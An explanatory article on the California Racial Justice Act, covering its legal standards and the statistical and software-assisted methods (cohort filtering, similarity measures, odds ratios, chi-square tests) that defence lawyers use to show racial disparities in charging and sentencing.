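# Using AI-assisted statistics to detect racial disparities in prosecution and sentencing

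## The law that lets defendants use racial statistics

The California Racial Justice Act, a 2020 state law, forbids the state to seek a conviction or impose a sentence on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin. Most of it is in section 745 of the Penal Code. The US Constitution already forbids racial discrimination in criminal cases, but the Act changes what kind of proof a court will accept. A defendant can rely on statistics, such as figures showing that the county's prosecutors charged people of other races less harshly for similar conduct. Producing such figures used to take a statistician. Software can now pull comparable cases from the records, run the tests and pass the results to a language model (a program that writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT), which drafts an account for the defence lawyer to use in a court filing. How far a judge should trust that account depends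 on the software, and at least as much on the older question of what a difference between racial groups can prove about one person's case.

### From arrest to sentence

A case usually begins when police arrest someone and send a report to the district attorney, the county's elected prosecutor. The district attorney's deputies decide which charges to file, if any. They often have a choice because the same facts can support a more or less serious charge. They can also add an enhancement, which is an allegation, such as use of a firearm, that lengthens the sentence. If the defendant has a prior serious or violent conviction, they can allege it as a "strike", which raises the sentence for the new crime. In a murder case, they can allege a "special circumstance", which exposes the defendant to death or life in prison without parole.

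Then the two sides bargain. At least 97% of convictions in California's state courts come from pleas, according to *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination* (Sutton, 2025), a brief from the Stanford Center for Racial Justice. A jury decides guilt in most of the rest. The judge sets the sentence, but the charges, enhancements and strikes largely fix its limits, so a deputy district attorney may have settled much of a prison term months before any judge considers it.

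These decisions are recorded very unevenly. Courts record the charges and the sentence, but plea offers, according to Sutton, often survive only as handwritten notes in prosecutors' files. Each stage also receives its cases from the one before. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more aggressively, more people from those neighbourhoods reach prosecutors, and a study of prosecutors alone will miss the effect of that policing.

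### Disparity, discrimination and confounders

A disparity is a difference between racial groups in how often or how severely the state charges or sentences them, whatever the cause. Discrimination is a difference in treatment caused by race. In 2019, California imprisoned Black men at 9.6 times the rate of white men, according to a California Budget & Policy Center figure cited in Stanford Law School's *The California Racial Justice Act of 2020, Explained*. This is a disparity, but the figure doesn't show what caused it. Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a critic of the Act cited in the same explainer, attributes racial gaps in incarceration to differences in who commits crimes.

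Her argument concerns a confounder, a factor linked to both race and the outcome that can create or hide a disparity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that prosecutors in a county ignore race and file the heavier of two robbery charges against 80% of defendants who carried a gun and 20% of those who did not. If 60 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants carried a gun, the heavier charge falls on 56 of the Black defendants and 38 of the white ones. This gap of 18 percentage points disappears when the analyst compares defendants with and without guns separately. With different numbers, equal overall rates can hide harsher treatment of Black defendants within each group.

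The obvious remedy is to compare similar cases, though some of the factors an analyst would want to hold equal may themselves be influenced by race. A prior conviction, the standard example, is a legitimate factor in sentencing but may also reflect where the police were looking ten years ago. Sutton argues that if a racial difference remains after an analysis controls for all relevant non-racial variables, there is some form of discrimination, whether deliberate, unconscious or built into institutional practice. Controlling for all of them is hard because an analyst can include only what somebody recorded.

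### McCleskey v. Kemp

In 1987, the US Supreme Court made this kind of reasoning nearly useless for claims under the federal Constitution. A Georgia court had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and his lawyers relied on a large study showing racial disparities in the state's death sentences. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, acknowledged a discrepancy that appeared to correlate with race. But the Court held in *McCleskey v. Kemp* that, even if the statistics were sound, a defendant must prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Statistics about a whole system did not prove that, because they combine many decisions by many people.

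The legal scholars Mario Barnes and Erwin Chemerinsky, cited in Stanford Law School's explainer, read the "purpose" standard as requiring proof that the government desired to discriminate, not just that it knew a policy would have a discriminatory effect. A second ruling, *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), made the evidence hard to get. To obtain prosecutors' records, a defendant first had to produce credible evidence that prosecutors could have prosecuted similar people of other races and had not, even though much of that evidence would be in the records.

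Both decisions set a minimum level of protection for defendants, and states may go further. North Carolina had done so for death sentences. California's Act covers charging, conviction and sentencing generally. Chien, Ball and Sundstrom, three professors who have studied the Act closely, call it a first-of-its-kind test for racial disparity that requires no showing of intent.

### What the defendant has to show

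Section 745 lists several violations. Its current wording appears in the California Legislature's *AB-1071 Criminal procedure* (2025). Subdivisions (a)(1) and (a)(2) cover biased conduct or racially discriminatory language by a judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror. The charging claim and the sentencing claim are the ones that rely on statistics.

The charging claim, subdivision (a)(3), has two requirements. The defendant must have faced a more serious charge or conviction than "similarly situated" people of other races who engaged in similar conduct. Prosecutors in the county must also have sought or obtained convictions for more serious offences more often against people of the defendant's race. The sentencing claim, subdivision (a)(4), applies the same two requirements to sentences for the same offence. In another version of the sentencing claim, the defendant shows that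 sentences in the county were longer when victims were of one race than when they were of another.

The comparison is limited to one county, so a pattern in Los Angeles does not establish a sentencing claim in Fresno. A defendant in a small county may have only a handful of comparable cases. The Act helps a little by letting defendants combine data across racial or ethnic groups they belong to.

People are "similarly situated" if the factors relevant to charging and sentencing are similar, even if the people are not identical. The legislature did not list the factors for charging, but for sentencing it referred to the state's court rules and whatever else the law lets a judge consider.

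Subdivision (h)(1) requires a "significant difference" but does not specify how large it must be. The original wording, preserved in the Orange County District Attorney's *Cal Pen Code § 745* (2021), required that "statistical evidence or aggregate data" demonstrate the difference. A 2022 amendment replaced this with the "totality of the evidence", which can include evidence that is not statistical. The amendment also lets judges consider statistical significance (roughly, a result that chance alone would rarely produce) but does not require them to find it. A defendant can therefore still win with a large gap based on few cases or, in principle, with no statistics.

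The defendant does not have to prove intentional discrimination. The prosecution can answer a disparity with race-neutral reasons, such as more serious injuries or longer criminal records among the group that fared worse. Unusually, the Act counts a reason only if implicit, systemic or institutional bias did not influence it. If the defence produces evidence that racially biased policing affected people's conviction histories, the judge must consider it, but the legislature did not specify what the judge should do after that.

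A successful statistical claim establishes more than a raw disparity, because it compares similar people and the prosecution has failed to explain the gap. It still does not prove discrimination, since nobody has had to show that race caused this defendant's charge or sentence.

It is less clear how firmly the prosecution must prove its reasons for a disparity. A 2026 bill would have required proof that those reasons more likely than not explained the disparity, and would have ruled out merely theoretical explanations (GovBuddy, *AB 1958*, 2026). The bill failed on the Assembly floor in May, with 33 votes for and 22 against, short of the 41 it needed (CalMatters, *AB 1958*, 2026).

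### Three stages and the remedies

A statistical claim normally passes through three stages, each with its own standard.

| Stage | What the defendant must offer | How strong it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (obtaining the state's records) | Good cause | A plausible account, based on specific facts, that a violation could have occurred |
| Prima facie showing | Facts that, if true, would establish a substantial likelihood of a violation | More than a mere possibility, less than "more likely than not" |
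| Evidentiary hearing | Proof of the violation | More likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") |

The discovery standard comes from a 2022 appeal ruling, in which the court called the standard minimal. Stanford Law School's explainer contrasts the ruling with *Armstrong*. Judges can black out private information or restrict who sees the records, and they must withhold the records if neither step would adequately protect a legal privilege or a constitutional right to privacy.

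At the prima facie stage, the judge considers what the defendant's facts would establish if true, so a mistake in the underlying data may not be discovered until the hearing. There, both sides can present statistics and expert witnesses, and the judge can appoint an independent expert. In 2025 the legislature declared that statistics can be enough for a prima facie showing and "may suffice" to prove the violation itself.

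If the defendant wins before judgment, the judge must choose a remedy, such as a mistrial, a new jury, lesser charges or the removal of enhancements. After judgment, the judge must vacate the conviction, or just the sentence if the violation affected only that. If the charging claim is the only violation, the judge may instead reduce the conviction to a lesser offence. No new sentence can exceed the old one, and any violation rules out the death penalty.

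For judgments entered before 2021, prosecutors can defeat a claim about biased conduct or language by proving beyond a reasonable doubt that the conduct or language did not contribute to the judgment. FDAP's *Impact of AB 256 Racial Justice Act for All on the RJA* (2022), a summary for defence lawyers, describes this exception as a requirement of prejudice. The exception does not cover the charging claim or the sentencing claim.

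### Past convictions and the 2025 amendments

The Act at first excluded people whose judgments dated from before January 1, 2021. AB 256, the 2022 amendment, opened it to them, as the Office of the State Public Defender's *AB 256 Racial Justice Act retroactivity* (2024) explains to prisoners and their families. The legislature staggered the change:

- from 2023, people under sentence of death, and people whose convictions threaten their immigration status;
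- from 2024, people serving felony sentences in prison or county jail;
- from 2025, people whose felony convictions became final in 2015 or later;
- from 2026, people with felony convictions of any age.

Most of them file a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a court to review whether a person's imprisonment is lawful. In these cases, some judges would not appoint a lawyer until the prisoner had made a prima facie showing, which a prisoner without a lawyer or any data could hardly do.

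Under AB 1071, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026, a prisoner who cannot afford a lawyer now gets one by pleading a "plausible allegation" of a violation. The California Court of Appeal (2026) has since ordered a trial judge who demanded more to vacate the denial. Prisoners can also request records while still preparing a petition. The state Supreme Court had agreed to decide whether a prima facie showing must come before discovery, but it dropped the case in December 2025 and pointed to the new wording (Ettinger, 2025, *Supreme Court puts off ruling on Racial Justice Act discovery issue*). AB 1071 also expressly applied section 745's definitions and standards to habeas petitions and let judges who find a violation before judgment order any remedy that no other law prohibits.

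The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1071* (2025) describes an earlier draft of the bill, which would have created a new petition for people in and out of custody, but the Senate later struck that petition. The remaining changes are mostly procedural, and the test for a significant difference stayed as the 2022 amendment had left it.

### Why lawyers turned to software

The California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), includes an estimate from elsewhere that people could file 100,000 claims under the Act. That number is a guess, and it covers claims about biased language as well as statistical ones. The same analysis gives firmer workload figures for the state Department of Justice, which had handled 142 habeas cases under the Act at an average of 80 hours each.

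Few criminal lawyers have the training to do the extra work that a statistical claim requires. Someone has to obtain the records, decide which cases are comparable, count outcomes by race, test the difference and explain it to a judge. The records may be scattered across agencies or may not exist. The sponsors of AB 1958 wrote in their bill that numerous counties keep no data, others have too few years of it, and small counties may never have enough cases for statistics. They were arguing for a change in the law, but Sutton also describes gaps in prosecutors' record-keeping. In a 2018 national survey, only about 40% of offices collected all seven measures that researchers considered basic.

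Sutton found from public records that district attorneys in at least 15 of California's 58 counties had hired the same firm, Sicuro Data Analytics, to help them, under contracts worth more than $6 million in total. The Los Angeles County public defender has set up a unit for claims under the Act, and the University of San Francisco's law clinic received a $1 million gift for such work. Such support for the defence is the exception. Lisa Romo of the Office of the State Public Defender called $2 million in new state money for older cases "a drop in the bucket" and told a symposium at Berkeley that defenders were overwhelmed and short of staff.

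Much of the work also repeats from one client to the next, because two people facing the same charge in the same county need nearly the same records and tables. Once a program has organised those records, it can run the comparison for the next defendant with little extra work, and a language model can turn the output into prose for a lawyer unfamiliar with terms like "odds ratio".

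## Finding similarly situated defendants in the records

A statistical claim begins with a cohort, the set of cases an analyst selects from the records as similarly situated and then compares by race. If the cohort mixes armed and unarmed robbers without distinguishing them, gun use becomes a confounder. The analyst chooses the records first because they limit which characteristics the analyst can use to select cases.

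### What the records contain

No single database in California follows every case from arrest to prison. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (CDCR), which runs the state prisons, records the offences, enhancements, sentences and sentencing counties of people in its custody. These records cover only people who were convicted and sentenced to prison. A man who gets probation after a prosecutor reduces his robbery charge to theft will not appear in them, although he may be exactly the comparison a defendant needs. Measures for Justice's *The California Criminal Justice Data Gap* (2019) reports that CDCR had no formal, public procedure for researchers to request data.

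The state Department of Justice's records include people who never went to prison, so they can support a charging claim. For *Proving Actionable Racial Disparity Under the California Racial Justice Act*, Chien, Ball and Sundstrom used the department's records of every adult arrest, charge, conviction and sentence over ten years. But according to Measures for Justice, the department estimated that up to 60% of arrest records had no disposition, meaning no entry for how the case ended. An analyst can't tell whether such a case ended in a dismissal or an unreported conviction.

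County prosecutors have the police reports and charging notes, which contain the details that distinguish one robbery from another. *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025), a staff memo from the state's advisory Committee on Revision of the Penal Code, warns that even the data prosecutors do collect may be inaccurate, incomplete or hard to obtain. The committee recommended wider access in 2023, but a bill that would have carried out most of that recommendation stalled in 2024, and the memo describes the available data as largely unchanged.

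The Paper Prisons Initiative, which Chien founded, built a free online tool from the justice department's records. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes the tool's two measures. Both show how often an event, such as an arrest, charge or sentence, happens to people of a chosen race in a county, one relative to that group's population and the other relative to the county's white population. Komarla, who runs an alternative platform, objects that users cannot control for things like earlier prison terms. The objection is sound for a cohort, since a county's residents are not similarly situated to its robbery defendants. A population rate may still help a lawyer argue for discovery, where the standard is low. In their own article, Chien and colleagues do control for criminal history.

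### Filtering cases: an example

Komarla's platform is Redo.io, a nonprofit service that works from prison records. Every six to eight months it requests them from CDCR under the state's public records law. The database covers about 95,000 people and has 75 variables in three linked tables:

- **Demographics:** each person's ethnicity, main offence, sentencing county and total sentence.
- **Current commitments:** every offence for which the person is now serving time, with its enhancements.
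- **Prior commitments:** the offences for which the person has completed a term.

Redo.io's *cdcr-offenses-data*, a published dataset with a guide, uses a scrambled version of the prison ID number to connect one person's entries across its tables. It omits acquittals, dismissed charges, misdemeanour convictions and sentences other than prison. The data therefore suit claims about sentencing much better than claims about charging, though studying only people who reached prison can bias even sentencing comparisons. CDCR also withheld gender, risk scores and information identifying offenders under 18, and would not guarantee that the rest was free of errors.

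Komarla gives the example of a lawyer who wants to show that Black people in Contra Costa County were oversentenced for firearm enhancements in robberies. The lawyer sets the sentencing county to Contra Costa, then filters for current commitments under Penal Code sections 211 or 212 (robbery) and an enhancement under section 12022. Each filter involves a choice that could change who is in the cohort.

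Filtering by county can give different results depending on the table used. The demographics table gives the county for the person's main offence, while the commitments table gives one for each offence. Someone whose main conviction came from Alameda County but who also committed a robbery in Contra Costa would pass a filter on one table and fail it on the other. The robbery filter also requires a decision about whether to include attempts. California Policy Lab's *Data Dashboards Documentation* (2026), a guide to public charts built from CDCR data, counts attempted robberies together with completed ones, but a lawyer might not want to.

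The enhancement filter is the riskiest. California Policy Lab lists the codes separately:

| Code | What it punishes | Usual addition to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 12022(a) | Being armed with a firearm | 1 year |
| 12022(b) | Using a deadly weapon | 1 year |
| 12022.1 | Offending while on bail | 2 years |
| 12022.5(a) | Using a firearm | 3, 4 or 10 years |
| 12022.53(b), (c), (d) | Using a firearm, firing it, or firing it and causing great injury, in specified felonies | 10 years, 20 years, or 25 years to life |
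| 12022.7(a) | Inflicting great bodily injury | 3 years |

A filter that accepted any code beginning with "12022" would treat a robbery committed with a knife, or while on bail, as a gun case. A filter that accepted only section 12022 itself would still include knife robberies, and would miss the 10-year and 20-year gun enhancements, which are probably the ones the lawyer cares about most. The search also needs to cover all eleven enhancement columns that Redo.io's commitments table has for each offence, and the separate rows for "case enhancements", which usually concern prior convictions. If the software checks only that a person has a robbery and a gun enhancement somewhere, it will include people whose gun enhancement belongs to a different crime.

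The lawyer can then exclude people with certain records, such as a prior violent felony or a "super strike" (a prior conviction for one of the most serious crimes, such as murder). This depends on ID numbers correctly linking each person's records. CDCR issues a new number when someone returns to prison after being fully discharged, and *cdcr-offenses-data* cautions that one person may have several numbers. Someone whose earlier prison term is under another number could look like a first-time prisoner.

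Finally, the lawyer splits the cohort by race, with non-Hispanic white people as the reference group, and chooses an outcome to compare. For sentence length, the commitments table is closer to what the lawyer needs than the demographics table, because it gives the time for each offence and its own enhancements. The total in the demographics table covers all of a person's current crimes, so it may include years unrelated to the robbery. CDCR enters death sentences as 100,000 or 1,000,000 months, and a single one would badly distort an average. California Policy Lab counts death sentences, life without parole and very long fixed terms as 60 years, which is also a convention but distorts the average less.

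The example has a deeper problem. Everyone in the finished cohort has the enhancement, so the lawyer can't use it to test whether Black robbers with guns receive the enhancement more often than white robbers with guns. The lawyer can only test whether, among people who received it, one group fared worse in some other respect, such as total time. Studying the enhancement itself would require dropping that filter, but the cohort would then include robbers who had no gun. The lawyer would need the police reports to identify them, because the prison tables have no field for whether a robber carried a gun.

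Komarla estimates that building a cohort takes 30 minutes on the platform, compared with hours or days by hand. Komarla presents quick revision as an advantage because a lawyer can add a control when a judge or opponent asks for it. The same speed also lets a lawyer try twenty definitions of the cohort and file the one with the largest gap. The other side would need to see the discarded versions to know whether this happened.

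### What "similar" means

The Act requires "similarly situated" people who engaged in "similar conduct", but a programmer can't tell from those phrases which data fields to match. The simplest reading treats people with the same charge as similar. This works well enough for the sentencing claim, which concerns people convicted of the same offence. For the charging claim, it can hide the disparity in dispute. Suppose a Black man and a white man do the same thing, and a prosecutor charges the Black man with human trafficking and the white man with pandering. An analyst who compares only trafficking defendants will leave the white man out of the comparison.

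Chien and colleagues therefore define similar conduct by looking across statutes. One of their case studies groups pimping, pandering and trafficking for prostitution, because prosecutors can charge the same conduct under several sections with different penalties. Another covers "wobblers", crimes that a prosecutor may charge as either a felony or a misdemeanour on the same facts. It compares only first-time offenders, so that differences in criminal record cannot explain who got the felony. This is a good way to make defendants similarly situated, but it doesn't help those with long records.

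A broader reading of "similarly situated" includes everyone the prosecutor could have charged. Sutton discusses gang enhancements, where an analyst could compare either only the cases in which prosecutors alleged one or all the cases whose evidence would have supported one. He compares this to employment law, where a court examining promotions often looks at all eligible employees, not just those promoted. The broader comparison is better for a charging claim, but it is much harder to make because someone has to read files and decide which uncharged cases qualified.

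Some judges want examples of individual cases as well as statistics. The staff of the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code knew of three statistical claims that had been decided after a full hearing by July 2025. Two failed partly because the defence had not produced examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. In a friend-of-the-court brief, the Fred T. Korematsu Center and others argue that defendants often could not meet such a requirement, and that statistics controlling for relevant factors should be enough for a hearing. An example lets a judge compare the facts of two cases closely, but one pair of cases can't establish a county-wide pattern, which the Act also requires.

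There is even some doubt about what to compare the cohort on. Santa Clara County (2024), in a legal guide to the Act, raises the question of whether "offense" includes enhancements when a court decides if one offence is more serious than another. If it does not, a racial gap in gun enhancements would not by itself support a charging claim, even if the lawyer had built the cohort carefully.

### Closer likeness, fewer cases

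Each added requirement makes the people in a cohort more alike but leaves fewer of them. Suppose a county has 640 robbery cases, and the analyst adds five yes-or-no requirements, such as a gun, an injury and a prior prison term. If half of the remaining cases meet each one, the cohort shrinks to 20. If one in five of those defendants is white, the comparison group is four people. If two of the four received the harsher sentence, the rate for white defendants is 50%, and one different decision would have made it 25% or 75%.

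In a case described in an opinion published by California Courts, the district attorney sought the death penalty for a man who had two other murder convictions and one for attempted murder, all from Los Angeles County. If only people with a similar record of killings are similarly situated to him, his own county may have nobody of another race to compare him with.

A lawyer who insists on near-identical cases may end up with a fair comparison that is too small to be persuasive. Sutton notes that federal courts hearing employment cases have distrusted small samples in which a minor change could reverse the disparity. The Act does not require defendants to be identical, so an analyst can enlarge the sample by dropping some matching requirements. Including more years also helps, but a new district attorney may have changed the charging policy during that time, and such changes are often poorly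 documented, according to Sutton.

### Similarity search

Exact filters reject a case that misses by a little. A similarity search ranks cases instead, by how close each one is to the client's. In Redo.io's version, each case becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, with one number for each feature relevant to sentencing, such as the severity of the offence or the degree of violence. The software then compares vectors using one of three measures:

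- **Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance between two cases. Square the difference on each feature, add the squares and take the square root. Smaller is closer.
- **Cosine similarity** is the angle between two vectors, expressed as a number. Multiply the cases feature by feature, add the products and divide by the lengths of both vectors. A score of 1 means that the features are in the same proportions.
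- **Tanimoto similarity** starts from the same sum of products, but divides it by the two squared lengths added together, minus that sum. A score of 1 means the cases are identical. With yes-or-no features, it is the number of features both cases have, divided by the number that at least one has.

Consider an invented client, written as (4, 1), whose offence scores 4 on a severity scale from 0 to 10 and who has served one prior prison term. The table compares three other people with this client, first using the raw numbers and then after dividing severity by 10 and prior terms by 5, so that both features run from 0 to 1.

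| Case | Severity, prior terms | Cosine | Tanimoto | Euclidean | Euclidean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| C | (7, 1) | 0.99 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

Each of the three is the best match on at least one measure. Cosine similarity ranks A first, even though A's crime was twice as severe and A has twice as many prior terms, because it depends only on proportions. That is useful for comparing documents of different lengths, where the method is common, but it makes little sense for crimes, since a minor robbery and a serious one can have the same proportions.

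Tanimoto similarity and raw Euclidean distance both rank B as the closest match, with an equally severe crime but two more prior terms. Rescaling puts C first because one prior term then counts as much as two points of severity, instead of one. By rescaling, the analyst changes how much a person's record counts relative to the crime, which is a legal judgement even if it looks like a routine technical step.

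Someone also had to score the client's offence as a 4 and decide how close a case must be to enter the cohort. A lawyer who files a result from such a search should be able to state the features, their scales, the similarity measure and the cut-off, and show whether the racial gap remains when these choices change. If the gap appears only under cosine similarity, it is more likely to come from the measure than from unequal treatment.

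### Matching and regression

Statistical matching also looks for near neighbours, but for everyone in the comparison, not just one client. The analyst pairs each Black defendant with a white defendant who has the same values on the chosen features, then compares outcomes within the pairs. Matching excludes defendants who have no counterpart. If the county's most severe cases all involve Black defendants, those cases will be excluded, and the result will describe only the range of severity where both groups appear.

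When exact matches are scarce, analysts often match people by propensity score. In a medical study, this score is a person's estimated chance of receiving a treatment, given their other characteristics. Komarla describes Redo.io as treating race as a "treatment" whose effect the analyst wants to isolate, although no court or prosecutor assigns race. The score is then the estimated chance that someone with particular case features belongs to one racial group. Two people can have the same score for different reasons, perhaps because one had a gun and the other a long record. The analyst therefore has to check afterwards that the matched groups have similar rates of guns, injuries and prior terms.

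Regression keeps all the cases and estimates how the outcome varies with race while the other recorded factors stay fixed. The Fred T. Korematsu Center defends this method in its brief. Regression makes better use of a small county's data than strict matching, but it needs assumptions about how the factors combine, for example that a third prior term raises the odds of a harsh charge by as much as the first. Where few white defendants have three prior terms, the estimate for them comes mostly from those assumptions.

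### Predicting the expected sentence

Another approach is to estimate the sentence a case would normally receive and look for people who received much more. Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, built a model for this from 57,080 federal sentences imposed in 2016 and 2017. It estimates the risk that a defendant will receive an unusually long sentence, whereas most courtroom prediction tools estimate the risk that a defendant poses to the public.

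The team first classified the recorded factors as legally relevant or irrelevant. The relevant factors were criminal history, details of the offence, the federal guideline calculation and mandatory minimums. The irrelevant factors were race, age, gender, education, citizenship, the judge's background, the court's location and whether the defendant pleaded guilty.

A first model then used only the relevant factors to estimate each case's expected sentence and the spread of sentences in such cases. The team flagged a sentence as "especially lengthy" if it was longer than the model estimated for 90% of cases with the same relevant factors. This cut-off is the expected sentence plus about 1.28 times the spread. For an expected sentence of 60 months, the cut-off would be about 73 months with a spread of 10 months and about 98 with a spread of 30. Long sentences vary by more months than short ones,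 so a fixed margin would have flagged almost none of the short sentences.

The relevant factors accounted for 89% of the variation in sentence length among cases the team kept out of training. The model flagged about 6% of sentences instead of the intended 10% because it slightly overestimated the spread.

A second model used only the irrelevant factors to predict which sentences the first had flagged. Its AUC was 0.64, which means that if one picks a flagged and an unflagged sentence at random, the model gives the flagged one a higher risk 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about 12% of people in the highest-risk fifth had a flagged sentence, though that was about four times the rate in the lowest fifth. The model's predictions are far too weak to show that a particular person's sentence resulted from bias.

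Meyer and colleagues point out that 0.64 falls in the range that the field calls "good", as do the scores of tools that courts already use against defendants. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is one of the institutions behind the model, but an article from the ACLU of Florida explains that meeting the usual standards does not mean the tool is good or improves anyone's life. Aaron Horowitz, the ACLU's chief data scientist and a member of the team, told Government Technology, "We're not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used."

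Some of the method's limits come from the data. The records leave out how plea bargains unfolded and much of what a judge learns in court, and some federal districts are missing. The "relevant" factors can themselves be biased. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that, after a change in the rules, more drug cases fell just above the drug weight that triggers harsher treatment, especially for Black and Hispanic defendants. There is also no independent list of sentences that were too long. The model learns what is normal from judges' past sentences, so if judges sentence a whole class of cases too harshly, the model will treat those sentences as normal.

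For a claim under the Act, the first model is more useful. Horowitz suggested that defence lawyers could use it to see how courts had sentenced comparable cases, which he said is hard for public defenders to do now. An analyst could then check whether sentences exceed the expected length more often for people of one race. The second model mixes race with geography, the judge and the other factors listed as irrelevant, so a high score could mean only that a defendant is in a harsh district. A Californian version would also need richer data than Redo.io's tables, which have offence codes but no equivalent of the federal guideline scores for each crime's details.

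### How race enters the data

All these methods use the race column as recorded. In CDCR's data, staff assign race and ethnicity administratively, and California Policy Lab warns that the entries may not match how people identify themselves or how other agencies recorded them. Analyses also group the categories differently. California Policy Lab reduces them to six, and combines Asian and Pacific Islander labels with affiliations such as Samoan and Hawaiian. Komarla compared white people separately with people recorded as "Mexican" and people recorded as "Hispanic". A lawyer who searched only for "Hispanic" could leave out many of the people the claim is about.

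Where race is missing, analysts sometimes infer it. A common method starts with the racial make-up of people in the census who share the person's surname, then adjusts for the make-up of the person's neighbourhood. The result is a probability, such as an 85% chance that someone is Hispanic. The method works better for surnames concentrated in one group than for names that many Black and white Americans share. Assigning each person their most likely race ignores the uncertainty, and the errors will cluster among people who live in neighbourhoods where their own group is a minority.

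Random errors in recorded race usually make a gap look smaller. If 60 of 100 Hispanic defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants received harsh sentences, the true gap is 20 percentage points. If clerks record a random 20 of the Hispanic defendants as white, 12 of those 20 will have harsh sentences. The recorded white rate then rises to 43% (52 of 120) while the Hispanic rate stays at 60%, so the gap falls to about 17 points.

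Errors linked to the outcome can widen the gap instead. If the 20 mislabelled people all received lighter sentences, the recorded Hispanic rate becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the white rate becomes 40 out of 120, or 33%. The gap more than doubles, to 42 points, without any change in how the court treated anyone.

Self-identification isn't obviously the right correction, because a prosecutor who discriminates reacts to the race he perceives, which may differ from the defendant's own description. But the prison's entry doesn't record that perception either, since prison staff made it after the prosecutor had chosen the charge and the judge had sentenced the defendant. In a small cohort, where moving two or three people between groups could erase a disparity, a lawyer would do well to check doubtful entries against court and police files before relying on the race column.

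## The disparity tests and what each one measures

Once an analyst has a cohort, a basic disparity test needs only four counts: how many people in each racial group had some outcome, such as a gun enhancement, and how many did not. Komarla sets them out in a two-by-two table, with a letter for each count:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | A | B | A + B |
| White | C | D | C + D |
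| Total | A + C | B + D | N |

Redo.io calculates three measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | [A ÷ (A + B)] ÷ [C ÷ (C + D)] |
| Odds ratio | (A × D) ÷ (B × C) |
| Chi-square | N × (AD − BC)² ÷ [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)] |

In a hypothetical county, 120 of 200 Black defendants and 46 of 100 white defendants receive an enhancement, so A is 120, B is 80, C is 46 and D is 54.

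### Rates and odds

The relative risk is one group's rate divided by another's. In the example, 60% divided by 46% is 1.30, so Black defendants received the enhancement 30% more often. A lawyer should also report the gap of 14 percentage points, because rates of 6% and 4.6% would give the same ratio with a gap of only 1.4 points.

The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number who did not. The odds are 120 to 80 (1.5) for Black defendants and 46 to 54 (0.85) for white defendants, which gives a ratio of 1.76. Black defendants' odds of receiving the enhancement were therefore 76% higher, but their rate was only 30% higher, so it would be wrong to write that they were 76% more likely to receive it.

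The odds ratio equals the relative risk multiplied by another ratio: the share of white defendants who escaped the outcome, divided by the share of Black defendants who escaped it. Here that is 54% divided by 40%, or 1.35. If the outcome is rare, nearly everyone in both groups escapes it, so this extra factor is close to 1 and the two measures almost agree. Komarla puts the limit at a prevalence of about 10%. The invented rates below all have the same relative risk:

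| Black rate | White rate | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.6% | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 60% | 46% | 1.30 | 1.76 |
| 90% | 69% | 1.30 | 4.04 |

Courts can confuse the odds ratio with the ratio of rates. In *People v. Windom*, four Black men accused of gang murder challenged the special circumstances that prosecutors had alleged against them. According to Contra Costa County Superior Court's *Court's Order Re* (2023), prosecutors had alleged the same special circumstance against 30 of 48 Black defendants and 22 of 41 other defendants in gang-murder cases. The judge found that Black defendants were 43.95% more likely to face it, but that figure comes from the odds ratio of 1.44. The rates were 62.5% and 53.7%, so Black defendants faced the allegation about 16% more often. The judge also correctly cited the gap of 8.9 percentage points.

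Relative risk depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Sutton describes the "four-fifths rule", an employment-law test that many federal courts have consulted. It flags possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. In his example, prosecutors do not seek the death penalty against 90% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants. Dividing 70 by 90 gives 78%, just below the 80% threshold. If the analyst instead counts the defendants against whom prosecutors did seek death, the rates are 30% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, which gives a relative risk of 3.

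The four-fifths rule works badly for rare, severe outcomes. If prosecutors sought the death penalty against 3% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants, the relative risk would still be 3, but the shares not facing it would be 97% and 99%, which easily pass the rule. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it measures the same size of disparity whichever outcome is used. In Sutton's example, it is 3.9 for seeking death and 1 divided by 3.9 for not seeking it.

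### Chi-square and the p-value

The two ratios measure the size of a gap, while the chi-square test measures how far the counts differ from what one would expect if race and the outcome were unrelated. In the invented county, 166 of the 300 defendants, or 55.3%, received the enhancement. At that rate, about 110.7 of the Black defendants and 55.3 of the white defendants would have received it. The actual count is 9.3 higher for Black defendants and 9.3 lower for white defendants.

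For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count. The four results add up to 5.29, which matches the shortcut formula. Software converts that total into a p-value of about 0.02.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) is the American Statistical Association's guidance on interpreting p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a particular statistical model is true. In the example, the model is that enhancements are unrelated to race. If that were so, about two of every 100 such cohorts would show a gap at least this large, in either direction.

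The probability that chance caused a gap depends partly on how common real disparities are, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that this probability is 2%, or that there is a 98% probability that race caused the gap. Suppose analysts test 1,000 charges, of which 100 have a real disparity, and the test detects 80 of those. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the test will also flag about 45 of the other 900 charges by chance. About 45 of the 125 flagged charges, or 36%, will therefore be false alarms, even though the cut-off is 5%.

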